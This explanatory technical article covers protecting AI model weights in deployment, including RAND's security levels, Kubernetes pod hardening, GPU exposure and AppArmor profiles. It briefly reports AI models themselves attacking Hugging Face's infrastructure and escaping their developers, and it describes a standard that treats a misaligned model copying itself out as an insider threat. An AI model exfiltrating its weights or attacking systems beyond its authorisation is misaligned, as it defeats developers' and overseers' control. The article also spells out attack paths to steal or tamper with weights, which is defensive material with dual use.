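# Securing AI Model Deployment: Container Isolation, Least-Privilege Policies and Encrypted Weights

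## How a model reaches production and what attackers want from it

An AI model in production consists of a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and a model server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests from a network. vLLM and NVIDIA Triton are two common model servers. Securing a deployment means stopping other people from copying the file, changing it, or taking over the program. Operators do this mostly with ordinary server security tools, such as containers, access rules, network limits and encryption. Model deployments are unusual because nearly all of the value is in one file, which the server has to read in full before it can answer any request.

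In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND makes the case for guarding that file. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A thief who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The developer also loses control over how people use the model. Many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that have already leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January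 2024.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A company might serve it from a shared Kubernetes cluster, a pool of machines that several teams or customers use at once. A 10-gigabit network link could carry the file out in under two minutes. A thief might not need all of it, because models rounded to four bits per parameter still perform decently. RAND advises defenders to assume that attackers will copy only this rounded version, which for this model is 35 GB.

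### Linux and Kubernetes in brief

Each machine in the cluster runs Linux. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, controls memory, disks, network cards and other devices. An ordinary program cannot reach the hardware directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the program's user account against the file's permissions, which set whether the file's owner, a group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. The owner can change these permissions at will. Root, the administrator's account, bypasses them almost entirely, so they offer little protection once an attacker has become root on the machine.

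A container image packages a program with its libraries and the command that starts it. The container runtime, a privileged program on the host, unpacks the image and starts the processes. Kernel features called namespaces hide the rest of the machine from these processes, and a seccomp filter can block some of their system calls. All containers on a machine still share its kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own.

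Kubernetes is software that distributes containers across many machines, called nodes. The smallest unit it places on a node is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. On a shared cluster, pods from unrelated users may run on the same node.

### From the registry to the API

The 140 GB file starts out in an object store, a network service for large files, or in a registry, which distributes numbered versions of images and models. Storage providers commonly encrypt their disks, but the service decrypts the file for any request with valid credentials, so this encryption protects against a stolen disk but not a copied access token. The release team, the storage administrators and every node that has to download the model can read the file. Anyone with write permission can replace it, and nodes that download it afterwards will run the replacement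 unless they check it. Large registries are also targets themselves. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had conducted the attack.

The usual web encryption protects the file from eavesdroppers only until it reaches the node, which then writes it to local disk. Disk encryption may cover this copy too, but a running kernel holds the disk key and decrypts the data for every process with permission to read it. Root on the node can read and change the file, and so can another pod if it is carelessly configured to expose the same directory with write access. Local copies also tend to remain longer than needed. A node may keep the 140 GB in a cache after the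 pod has gone, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers bypass a security system.

Kubernetes then mounts the directory inside the container, where the model server can read the weights as an ordinary, unencrypted file. An operator can make the mount read-only, which stops the server from altering the weights, but the server must still be able to read them. An attacker who gets code to run inside the server process can therefore read them too.

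The server reads the file into CPU memory, normally unencrypted. The kernel also keeps some of the file's contents in its page cache, an in-memory store of file data that all containers on the host share. Anyone with root on the node can read and modify the server's memory. If the node is a virtual machine, so can anyone who controls the hypervisor.

The server then copies the weights into GPU memory. This model does not fit on one 80 GB GPU, so the server splits the weights across at least two, and usually more because answering requests also takes memory. The weights are again unencrypted unless the operator uses protected hardware modes. The server process works on them directly, and privileged software on the host can access them through the GPU driver.

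The API is the network interface through which customers send and receive text, usually over an encrypted connection. The weights do not leave the machine through the API, but each answer is computed from them and carries a little information about them.

The deployment guide in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit and limiting access by role. Both are sound, but on the path just described, encryption stops protecting the weights once the server opens the file. After that, their security depends on the kernel, the container's boundaries and the honesty of whoever runs the machine.

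### Four harms and five attackers

Weight theft means copying the weights from storage, memory or a transfer, and the thief's disadvantage is that a lot of data has to leave. A limit on outgoing traffic will not catch tampering, because an attacker who wants the model to perform worse, or to misbehave on a chosen phrase, may only need to change a small part of the file. Intruders who hijack computing power ignore the model and use the expensive GPUs for something else. RAND's examples of real attacks include the "cryptojacking" of Tesla, reported in 2018, in which intruders mined cryptocurrency on the company's computers. Query-based extraction requires no break-in, because the attacker recovers parameters or trains an imitation from the answers that the API gives to any customer.

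Attackers start with different levels of access. A remote user has only an API account, and must either find a flaw in the serving software or work with the model's answers. Another tenant already runs a pod on the same node and shares its kernel. An attacker who publishes a malicious image or model needs the company to download it. Some model file formats can run code as they load, so a malicious model file can be as dangerous as a malicious program.

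Insiders have working credentials. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and not every insider means harm. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee by posing as a campaign for openness or for slower AI development, whichever suits the employee's convictions.

The hardware operator, often a cloud provider, controls the machine beneath the kernel. The company may trust the provider but still worry about one of its technicians or an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems.

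### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5, and the published scores are approximate summaries of their opinions rather than calculated averages. RAND generally assigns a defensive measure to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

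| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on a served model |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control and logs; least privilege; 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only; 256-bit encryption; keys in a key management system; a watch on stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines; interfaces that hinder bulk copying; two-person approval of sensitive code; integrity checks on software |
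| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; strict lists of permitted applications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights |

Containers, AppArmor and SELinux are ways to meet broader requirements in these benchmarks, which do not list them separately. The main requirements are least privilege at SL1 and, from SL3 upwards, a smaller attack surface and independent layers of defence. RAND calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

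RAND's SL3 benchmark requires that devices storing weights do not share a machine with less secure applications, and specifically not with other organisations. A cluster that mixes tenants on its nodes therefore stays at SL2 at best, however good its container settings, until the company reserves nodes for the model. Some of RAND's numbers also suit the 140 GB model poorly, because RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind. One of its options for SL3 allows approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each and suggests a cap of 50 accounts. Fifty colluding accounts could extract the 35 GB version in a month. Limits that scale with the size of the file suit this model better. The SL4 ceiling is about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 7 GB for this model, and at that rate extracting the compressed copy would take five years. RAND concedes that rate limits may stop working if much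 smaller models become dangerous.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels cover theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not integrity or availability, though the 2024 report notes that its SL3 practice of comparing software with a read-only reference copy could also help against tampering.

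Later work has mostly kept the levels and built on them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by making covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Nevo proposes a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to reach the top level, which RAND had said was not yet possible. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the method to research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels.

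*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most substantial revision. It adds integrity and availability to the goals and treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones that run only tested and signed code and have physically limited outgoing bandwidth. The design is mainly for a laboratory automating its own research on a network with no outside connections, so a company with a public API can adopt only parts of it. The draft also finds today's accelerators inadequate because memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protected hardware in the CPU, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

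Few outsiders can check which security level the leading companies have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart gave her own estimate that most frontier laboratories were at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and that Reuters could not verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither is "even fully" at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The evidence is thin, but all of it suggests that the companies' defences might stop criminals and would probably not stop a determined state.

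RAND's levels rank attackers by resources. For someone configuring a cluster, the starting position matters just as much.

| Attacker | Stage of first access | What still stands between them and the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | API | The serving software; for extraction, only limits on queries |
| Another tenant | Node, through the shared kernel | The container boundary and the node's file permissions |
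| Author of a malicious image or model | Registry, then the container | Checks before loading; afterwards, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Insider | Registry or object store | The scope of their credentials, and colleagues' approval |
| Operator of the hardware | Node disk, CPU memory and GPU memory | Encryption keys held elsewhere, and protected memory |

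## How a container confines a model server

Linux confines a container through several separate kernel restrictions. When Kubernetes places the example's pod on a node, its agent there, the kubelet, passes the pod's specification to the container runtime. The runtime sets up these restrictions for a new process and starts the model server in it. Each restriction covers a different kind of access, and an operator can loosen most of them individually.

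### What each restriction stops

Namespaces limit what a process can see. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* lists network and process namespaces among those a pod gets by default. The process namespace gives each pod its own process IDs and hides other tenants' processes, so an intruder in a neighbouring pod cannot attach a debugger to the model server and read the weights from its memory. Namespaces do not stop an attack on the shared kernel, because an intruder who can overwrite kernel memory can bypass all of them.

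Control groups, or cgroups, let the operator limit the memory and processor time that a group of processes uses. If the group reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough, the kernel kills a process inside it. A malicious container with a memory limit therefore cannot take down a model server on the same node by exhausting the node's memory. However, an intruder can mine cryptocurrency on GPUs already assigned to a pod without exceeding any limit. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* warns that ordinary metrics rarely reveal such mining, because AI training keeps GPUs busy anyway. Cgroups also control which device files a container may open.

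Capabilities divide root's powers into about forty parts that the kernel checks separately. For example, CAP_SYS_MODULE covers loading code into the kernel, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting filesystems and much else. A process can run as root and hold none of them. If an intruder becomes root in a container that lacks CAP_SYS_MODULE, the intruder cannot load a rootkit into the kernel. Dropping capabilities does not stop the intruder from reading files that the server's account can already read, including the weights, because the server needs no capability to open them.

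Seccomp filters system calls. The container runtime gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every call. The filter can check the call's number and simple arguments but not the memory that an argument points to, so it can block a type of call, such as opening files, but not the opening of one particular file. The default profile in Docker, a widely used container tool, is an allowlist. Docker calls it "moderately protective" and says it disables about 44 of more than 300 calls. The profile stops an ordinary container from creating a user namespace, a step that intruders have used to reach kernel code normally reserved for root. It does not stop a compromised server from copying the weights, because the server needs the same calls to open, read and send data in its normal work.

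Mounts determine which files a process can see. The runtime builds a directory tree from the image, adds the volumes in the specification, and makes this tree the container's entire filesystem, so other directories on the host have no path inside it. Mounting the weights read-only stops an intruder in the server from leaving backdoored weights for the next replica to load, but not from copying the weights or altering them in the server's memory. A careless mount can undo the container's other restrictions. Alibaba Cloud gives the example of the runtime's control socket. A process that can use this socket can make the privileged runtime start a new container with any settings.

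### Root inside the container and outside it

Linux identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0. By default, root in a container is also number 0 on the host. An intruder who breaks out of a container running as root is therefore root on the host, as Kubernetes (2026) explained when announcing stable support for user namespaces in version 1.36. Dropping capabilities weakens this account, but it is still number 0, which owns most of the host's system files.

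A user namespace gives the accounts in a container different user IDs on the host. The kubelet assigns each pod its own block of 65,536 host IDs, starting no lower than 65,536, and the kernel adds the start of the block to every ID used inside. If a pod's block starts at 131,072, root in the container is user 131,072 on the host, and user 2000 is user 133,072. Host accounts normally have IDs below 65,536, so neither of these users owns any of the host's files. No two pods on a node share a block, which also limits what an escaped process can do to other pods. Capabilities apply only inside the namespace, and some, such as CAP_SYS_MODULE, have no effect.

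A pod has to request a user namespace with the setting `hostUsers: false`. Early versions had to change the owner of every file in the pod's volumes, which was slow on large volumes. The kernel now translates user and group IDs when it mounts the volume and leaves the files on disk unchanged. As a result, the pod can read and write its volumes as it could without a user namespace. The feature protects the host and other pods if a process escapes the container, but it does not protect the weights from the server that mounts them.

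The filesystem must also support the translation. Common local filesystems such as ext4 and xfs do, but Linux's client for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, does not. A company that keeps one copy of the 140 GB model on NFS for all its nodes must either copy it to local disks or do without user namespaces.

Kubernetes (2025) demonstrated that user namespaces mitigate two known flaws, CVE-2024-21626 and CVE-2022-0492. In a later post, Kubernetes (2026) warns that user namespaces are not effective against vulnerabilities in the kernel itself and should be combined with seccomp. The warning about kernel vulnerabilities is slightly too broad, because CVE-2022-0492 was itself a kernel flaw, a missing permission check. It does hold for flaws that let an intruder overwrite kernel memory, including the record of which account a process belongs to.

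User namespaces for pods also leave the kubelet and the runtime running as root on the host. A separate feature, which reached beta in version 1.37 in September 2026, lets operators run these components in a user namespace too, but the upgrade does not do this automatically on existing clusters.

An older and simpler measure is to run the server as an ordinary user. According to vLLM's *Using Docker*, the official vLLM image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root by default for backward compatibility, but it also contains a user with ID 2000. Without a user namespace, that user has ID 2000 on the host too, and so does the server in every other pod that runs the image this way. The image also puts the user in group 0, which is root's group on the host. It therefore makes sense to combine this measure with a user namespace.

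Some programs, such as sudo, have a setuid bit that makes them run with their owner's rights, usually root's. The no-new-privileges flag makes the kernel ignore this bit for a process and everything it starts. An intruder running as user 2000 then cannot become root in the container by exploiting a bug in sudo, but could still do so with a kernel exploit.

A read-only root filesystem stops intruders from changing the server's program files or leaving tools among them, but it does not stop them from running code in memory or writing to the server's scratch space.

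### A specification for the 70-billion-parameter model

A Kubernetes specification for the example could look like this. Network rules and credentials need additional settings.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: model-70b
spec:
  hostUsers: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 2000
    runAsGroup: 0
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
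  - name: server
    image: registry.example.com/vllm-server:1.0
    args: ["--model", "/models/70b", "--tensor-parallel-size", "4"]
    env:
    - name: HOME
      value: /tmp
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      limits:
        cpu: "32"
        memory: 128Gi
        nvidia.com/gpu: 4
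    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models
      readOnly: true
    - name: scratch
      mountPath: /tmp
    - name: shm
      mountPath: /dev/shm
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: model-70b
      readOnly: true
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 20Gi
  - name: shm
    emptyDir:
      medium: Memory
      sizeLimit: 16Gi
```

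The weights come from a persistent volume claim, a request for storage that Kubernetes manages, so the pod needs no access to the host's directories. Both `readOnly` lines restrict only this pod, so only the release process should have write access to the same storage. AMD's *Example* for serving the Kimi-K3 model follows the same pattern, with a router and a model server that both mount the model's volume read-only.

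The server can write only to `/tmp` and shared memory. Kubernetes creates both empty and deletes them with the pod. `HOME` points to `/tmp` because vLLM keeps a cache in its home directory, including code compiled for the model. vLLM's documentation suggests keeping this cache on a persistent volume so that new containers start faster. For a sensitive model, the faster start isn't worth the risk, because an intruder could plant code in the cache for the next container to run. The server will fail if it tries to write anywhere else, and operators usually find the other paths it needs by testing.

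The server runs as user 2000 with no capabilities. It needs none because it listens on a port above 1024 and opens only files that its account can read. The setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` turns on the no-new-privileges flag, and `RuntimeDefault` selects the runtime's standard seccomp profile. Without `RuntimeDefault`, Kubernetes applies no seccomp filter to the pod unless the node's administrator has changed the default.

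The pod specifies four 80 GB GPUs, which leaves at most 180 GB for requests in progress after the weights are loaded. The 128 GiB memory limit can be smaller than the model because the server passes the weights to the GPUs as it reads them, and the kernel discards cached file contents before it kills a process. `hostUsers: false` is the setting to test first, because Kubernetes' published requirements for it cover kernels, filesystems and runtimes, but not GPUs.

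### Comparison with the Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three levels. Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline blocks known ways of gaining privileges, and Restricted follows current hardening practice but is compatible with fewer workloads. Kubernetes can enforce a level through admission control, which rejects any pod that fails a check. An administrator turns this on by labelling a Kubernetes namespace, which is a named group of workloads, unrelated to kernel namespaces. Administrators can tighten a cluster gradually, and Snyk shows how to enforce Baseline while logging every pod that would fail Restricted.

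| Setting | Example pod | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Off | Must be off | Must be off |
| Host's network, process and IPC namespaces | Not shared | Sharing forbidden | Sharing forbidden |
| Capabilities | All dropped | May add only 13 listed ones | Must drop all; may add back NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Seccomp | Runtime default | May be unset, but not explicitly off | Runtime default or a custom profile |
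| Ordinary user | User 2000 | No rule | Required, but waived with a user namespace |
| No-new-privileges | On | No rule | Required |
| Directories from the host | None | Forbidden | Forbidden, and only eight volume types allowed |
| Weights read-only | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Read-only root filesystem | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| User namespace | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Limits on memory and GPUs | Set | No rule | No rule |

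The example passes Restricted, but it would also pass with the weights mounted writable, because the standards control where a volume comes from, not whether the pod can write to it. This is a serious gap for a model server, so read-only mounts need a separate rule. Alibaba Cloud recommends Gatekeeper, an admission control add-on, to reject things like writable root filesystems. Both standards also prevent a pod from turning off the default AppArmor profile and limit its choice of SELinux type. AppArmor and SELinux provide controls over individual files and operations.

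### How a GPU enters a container

A GPU needs software on both sides of the container boundary. The driver's kernel module runs on the host, and programs communicate with it through device files. ssup2's *Container NVIDIA GPU* lists these files for a container with four GPUs: `/dev/nvidia0` to `/dev/nvidia3` for the GPUs, `/dev/nvidiactl` for control, and two files for memory that the CPU and GPU share. The container's cgroup has a matching entry for each file, and the kernel would block the container from opening the file without it. The server also needs driver libraries that match the host's kernel module. An image builder cannot know which version a node will have, so these libraries usually come from the host when the container starts.

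The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the GPU device files and libraries to the container. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the toolkit as a thin wrapper around runc, the program that creates the container. The wrapper adds a hook to the container's configuration and calls runc as usual. After creating the container, but before the server starts, runc runs the hook. The hook checks the configuration for the GPUs the container should have, then calls a command-line tool that adds their device files and libraries. Flaws in the toolkit can be so serious because it normally does all this with root privileges on the host, partly based on settings from the container.

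One of those settings is an environment variable, `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`. If an image or pod sets it to "all", the pod gets every GPU on the node without requesting any, unless the administrator has configured the toolkit to ignore the variable for unprivileged containers. The driver keeps different programs' GPU memory separate, so another tenant could not read the weights just by getting access to the GPUs. They could still use the GPUs for free and look for flaws in the driver.

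The Container Device Interface is a newer arrangement in which the host prepares a file that lists the devices and libraries for each GPU. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* describes an NVIDIA service that regenerates the file when the driver changes. Kubernetes' *Architecture* page for its NVIDIA driver describes a program on each node that reports the available GPUs and uses the interface to add the allocated ones to a pod.

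With either method, every container that has a GPU can send commands directly to the same kernel module through ioctl, a general-purpose system call that the default seccomp profile has to allow. In *GPUnion*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that namespaces, cgroups, seccomp and the NVIDIA toolkit prevent any container on their university GPU-sharing platform from affecting the host or its neighbours. Their case studies measured utilisation and job migration, not resistance to attack. SGLang's *Deploy On Kubernetes*, the guide for another common model server, says that containers cannot fully isolate GPUs, and the shared kernel module supports this view.

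### Why GPU serving loosens the settings

Shared memory is often the first reason to loosen a container's isolation. A server that splits a model across several GPUs usually runs one process per GPU, and the processes exchange data through `/dev/shm`, a filesystem held in memory. Docker limits it to 64 MB by default, which Mikihands' *Essential Settings for AI/Data Workloads* (2025) identifies as a common cause of "No space left on device" errors. The command in vLLM's documentation avoids this limit with `--ipc=host`, which makes the container use the host's shared memory. The server can then see data that other programs keep there and, if it runs as root, can probably read and change that data.

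According to the same documentation, a larger private area also works. vLLM's Kubernetes manifest, as hosted by Mintlify, mounts 2 GiB of memory at `/dev/shm`. The right size is uncertain. In a forum thread, *What should be /dev/shm size for larger models*, an operator reports that models with more than 20 billion parameters crashed at startup with 8 GiB and worked with 16 GiB, even on a single GPU. Based on this one report, the example allows 16 GiB, which counts towards the pod's memory limit.

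Containers that share data on the same GPUs have had a better reason to use the host's IPC namespace. LMCache is a tool that stores intermediate results outside the model server, and its *Deployment Guide* describes a newer mode that makes sharing the host's namespace unnecessary. So far the mode works with vLLM but not with SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software.

When a model is too large for one machine, SGLang splits each of its layers across nodes. The nodes must communicate often, and Kubernetes advises fast links between them. SGLang's guide connects the pod directly to the host's network to avoid losing performance. The pod can then reach services that listen only on the node itself, and rules for pod traffic often no longer apply to it. It also loses its user namespace, because Kubernetes by default rejects a pod that combines one with host networking. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607*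 (2025) adds an option to allow the combination, but it is still experimental. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on one machine, so it can avoid these problems.

The network card is usually the reason a model server's container runs in privileged mode. Fast multi-node serving uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a card reads and writes another machine's memory without involving the kernel in each transfer. The container therefore needs the card's device files and permission to lock memory in place. SGLang's two-node example for DeepSeek-R1, which uses 16 GPUs, provides both by making the whole container privileged. It also shares the host's network and IPC namespaces, mounts the weights from a host directory with write access, and allows code that comes with the model to run. According to the guide, privileged mode "isn't secure", and a plugin for sharing RDMA devices is future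 work.

A less drastic option is AMD's *Example* for running SGLang across several machines, which passes in the device directory `/dev/infiniband` and adds one capability, IPC_LOCK. This still fails Baseline, whose 13 allowed capabilities do not include IPC_LOCK, but it is a much smaller exception. A second multi-GPU example from SGLang adds IPC_LOCK and also turns on privileged mode, which already includes every capability. Some published commands loosen isolation even for a single machine. vLLM's command for AMD GPUs switches seccomp off, and its command for Intel GPUs uses privileged mode, while its command for NVIDIA GPUs does neither.

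### What privileged mode removes

A privileged container receives every capability and, as FAUN.dev's *Privileged Mode & Capabilities* explains, access to all the host's hardware devices. The runtime also doesn't apply the seccomp filter or the AppArmor or SELinux confinement, and it doesn't hide or write-protect the sensitive kernel settings in `/proc` and `/sys`. The container keeps its own namespaces, directory tree and memory limit, but root inside it can get around most of these.

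If another tenant has a privileged pod on the node that serves the 70-billion-parameter model, the host's disks appear in that pod as device files. The tenant can mount the disk that holds the node's copy of the model and read all 140 GB. Disk encryption does not prevent this, because the decrypted disk is also available as a device. If the model server is privileged, an intruder who gains root in it can do the same, and can also remount the server's read-only weights as writable.

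The settings in the example's specification don't protect it from a privileged pod on the same node. The administrator has to enforce at least Baseline for every workload that can run on that node, and any pod that needs privileged mode should run on different machines.

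## AppArmor and SELinux rules for a model server

The pod specification for the 70-billion-parameter model determines which directories are visible to the server and which volumes it can write to. With AppArmor or SELinux, an administrator can also list the files, devices and operations that the server may use. Both provide mandatory access control (MAC), in which the administrator sets the rules and a program cannot change them, even as root inside its container. A node normally runs one or the other. Ubuntu and Debian enable AppArmor by default, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) uses SELinux.

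### The order of the checks

Suppose the server opens `/models/70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors`, one of thirty files that together hold the weights. It passes the kernel the system call number, some option flags and the memory address of the file's path.

The seccomp filter runs first and receives only the name's address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this limit prevents a common attack in which another thread in the server replaces the name after the filter approves it and before the kernel uses it. The documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other protections, such as a Linux Security Module (LSM).

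Next, the kernel finds the file and checks its ordinary permissions. In the example, the call fails at once unless user 2000 or group 0 has the right to read the file. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* notes that when this check fails, the kernel does not use the SELinux rules and logs no SELinux denial. An operator who finds no denial in the log should therefore check the file's owner and permissions.

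If the ordinary permissions allow the access, the kernel calls an LSM hook. In *Linux Security Modules*, Smalley, Fraser and Vance describe hooks as functions that the kernel calls at critical points in its own code, for example before it grants access to a file. The framework also adds security fields to the kernel's records of processes, files and sockets. Modules such as AppArmor and SELinux register functions for the hooks and decide whether to allow the access; the framework provides no protection without such modules. The modules use the kernel's own record of the file, so changing the file name in the server's memory at this point has no effect.

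An LSM can only deny access that the ordinary permissions would allow. An AppArmor rule that lets the server write to `/models` does not make a read-only mount writable or give user 2000 any new rights.

| Check | Information available when the server opens the file | What the administrator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | Call number, option flags, address of the name | Whether the server may open files at all |
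| Ordinary permissions | User 2000 and group 0; the file's owner, group and permissions | Whether this account may read this file |
| AppArmor | The server's profile and the file's path | Whether this profile may read files under this path |
| SELinux | The labels of the server and the file | Whether processes with this label may read files with that one |

The hooks also apply to root, which ordinary permissions barely restrict. According to Debian's AppArmor manual page, *apparmor.7*, a confined process cannot, for example, load kernel modules or reboot the system, even as root.

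When a model server sends a command to a GPU, seccomp receives a command code and a number that stands for an open file. An LSM such as AppArmor or SELinux can identify that file as `/dev/nvidia0`, and SELinux can also restrict which command codes a process may use on a type of device. Neither module examines the data sent with the command, so an intruder in the server can still send malformed data to the GPU driver through the devices the server needs.

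### An AppArmor profile for the example

An AppArmor profile lists what a program may do, and AppArmor blocks everything else. The administrator loads the profile into the node's kernel, and the container runtime applies it when the server starts. The following profile would suit the example on a node with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

```
abi <abi/4.0>,
include <tunables/global>

profile model-70b {
  include <abstractions/base>

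  # The server's programs, libraries and settings
  /{usr,opt}/** mrix,
  /etc/** r,
  @{PROC}/** r,
  /sys/devices/** r,

  # Weights: read, never write
  /models/{,**} r,
  audit deny /models/{,**} wl,

  # Scratch space and shared memory
  /tmp/{,**} mrwkl,
  /dev/shm/{,**} mrwkl,

  # GPUs
  /dev/nvidia[0-7] rw,
  /dev/nvidiactl rw,
  /dev/nvidia-uvm{,-tools} rw,

  # Network
  network inet stream,
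  network inet dgram,
  network netlink raw,

  # No mounting and no tracing
  deny mount,
  deny remount,
  deny ptrace (trace, tracedby),
}
```

In a file rule, `r` means read, `w` write, `k` lock and `l` create a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. The letter `m` lets the server load a file as program code, and `ix` lets it start a program that then runs under the same profile. The paths are the ones the container uses, so `/models` is the mounted volume, not a host directory of that name.

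AppArmor would block writes to the weights even without the `deny` line, because no other rule allows them. The line keeps the weights protected if a colleague later adds a broad rule to fix an unrelated error, because an explicit denial overrides an ordinary rule that allows the same access. AppArmor does not normally log explicit denials, so the `audit` keyword turns on logging for this one. A model server has no reason to write to its own weights, so even one such log entry deserves an investigation.

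The server has broad access to `/tmp` because vLLM compiles code for the model there and then loads it. An intruder could also put native code there and run it. Docker's sample nginx profile blocks `/bin/sh` and `/bin/dash`, but doing the same here would not help much because an intruder inside a model server already has Python, which can open files and network connections just as well.

The GPU rule covers all eight devices, although the pod uses four, because GPUs usually keep their host numbers inside a container. One pod may have GPUs 0 to 3 and another 4 to 7. The profile blocks the server from using other kinds of device, while the container's cgroup limits it to the four GPUs that Kubernetes assigned.

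The `deny mount` and `deny remount` lines stop an intruder from making the read-only weights writable, even if another flaw has given the server the privilege to do so. The `ptrace` line stops the server from attaching a debugger to other processes. It also stops other processes from attaching one to the server, which the standard rules in `abstractions/base` would otherwise allow. However, some methods of sharing memory between a server's own processes count as tracing, so an operator should test this line with several GPUs.

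AppArmor denies access to everything the profile leaves out, so the server cannot read, for example, an access token that Kubernetes places under `/run/secrets`. The profile also grants no capabilities. AppArmor's manual warns that some capabilities make confinement merely advisory, because a process that can load kernel modules can get around any profile.

The network rules allow TCP and UDP connections to any address. AppArmor 5.0 can restrict addresses and ports, but this depends on the features declared in the profile's `abi` line and those of the node's kernel. If the two sets of features do not match, AppArmor may silently turn a rule for one address and port into permission for all TCP connections. It is therefore risky to rely on the profile alone to limit where the server can send data.

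To use the profile, the operator adds three lines to the pod's `securityContext`:

```yaml
appArmorProfile:
  type: Localhost
  localhostProfile: model-70b
```

Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Access to Resources with AppArmor* explains that the cluster has no built-in way to load profiles onto nodes, and that the scheduler does not check which nodes have them. If the profile is missing, the container does not start. This is safe, but a new node that joins during a surge in demand cannot serve the model until someone loads the profile. An administrator can load it on every node, or label the nodes that have it and restrict the pod to those. OpenStack's *About AppArmor* uses the Security Profiles Operator, a Kubernetes add-on that loads and unloads profiles across nodes.

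Kubernetes identifies a profile only by name, so a node with an outdated version of the profile will still accept the pod. The file `/proc/1/attr/current` in the container shows the active profile's name and mode, but not its contents.

### What the default profile leaves open

Without a custom profile, the container runtime normally applies a generic one. The version in an older copy of Docker's documentation, hosted by Google, allows all networking, capabilities and files, then forbids mounting and access to some sensitive paths under `/proc` and `/sys`. A generic profile has to be this permissive because its author cannot know which files each program needs.

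The default profile therefore protects the host's kernel settings but not the weights. If someone mounts the volume writable by mistake, the server can overwrite the model. The custom profile would block the write, so it is a useful second layer where the Pod Security Standards do not catch the mistake.

The default profile also does not fully separate containers from each other. In containerd, a widely used container runtime, it lets processes trace each other if they run under the same profile. A comment in the source describes these as processes within the container, but every container with the default profile has the same profile name, so the rule also covers processes in other containers. Process namespaces, not AppArmor, keep one container from tracing another.

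### Complain mode and enforce mode

In enforce mode, the default, AppArmor blocks and logs any operation the profile does not allow. In complain mode, it logs the operation but allows it. Administrators use complain mode to find out what a new profile would break, and can easily forget to switch it off. Docker's sample status report lists 14 loaded profiles, only one of them in enforce mode. In complain mode, the example's server could read the access token or any other file that the ordinary permissions allow.

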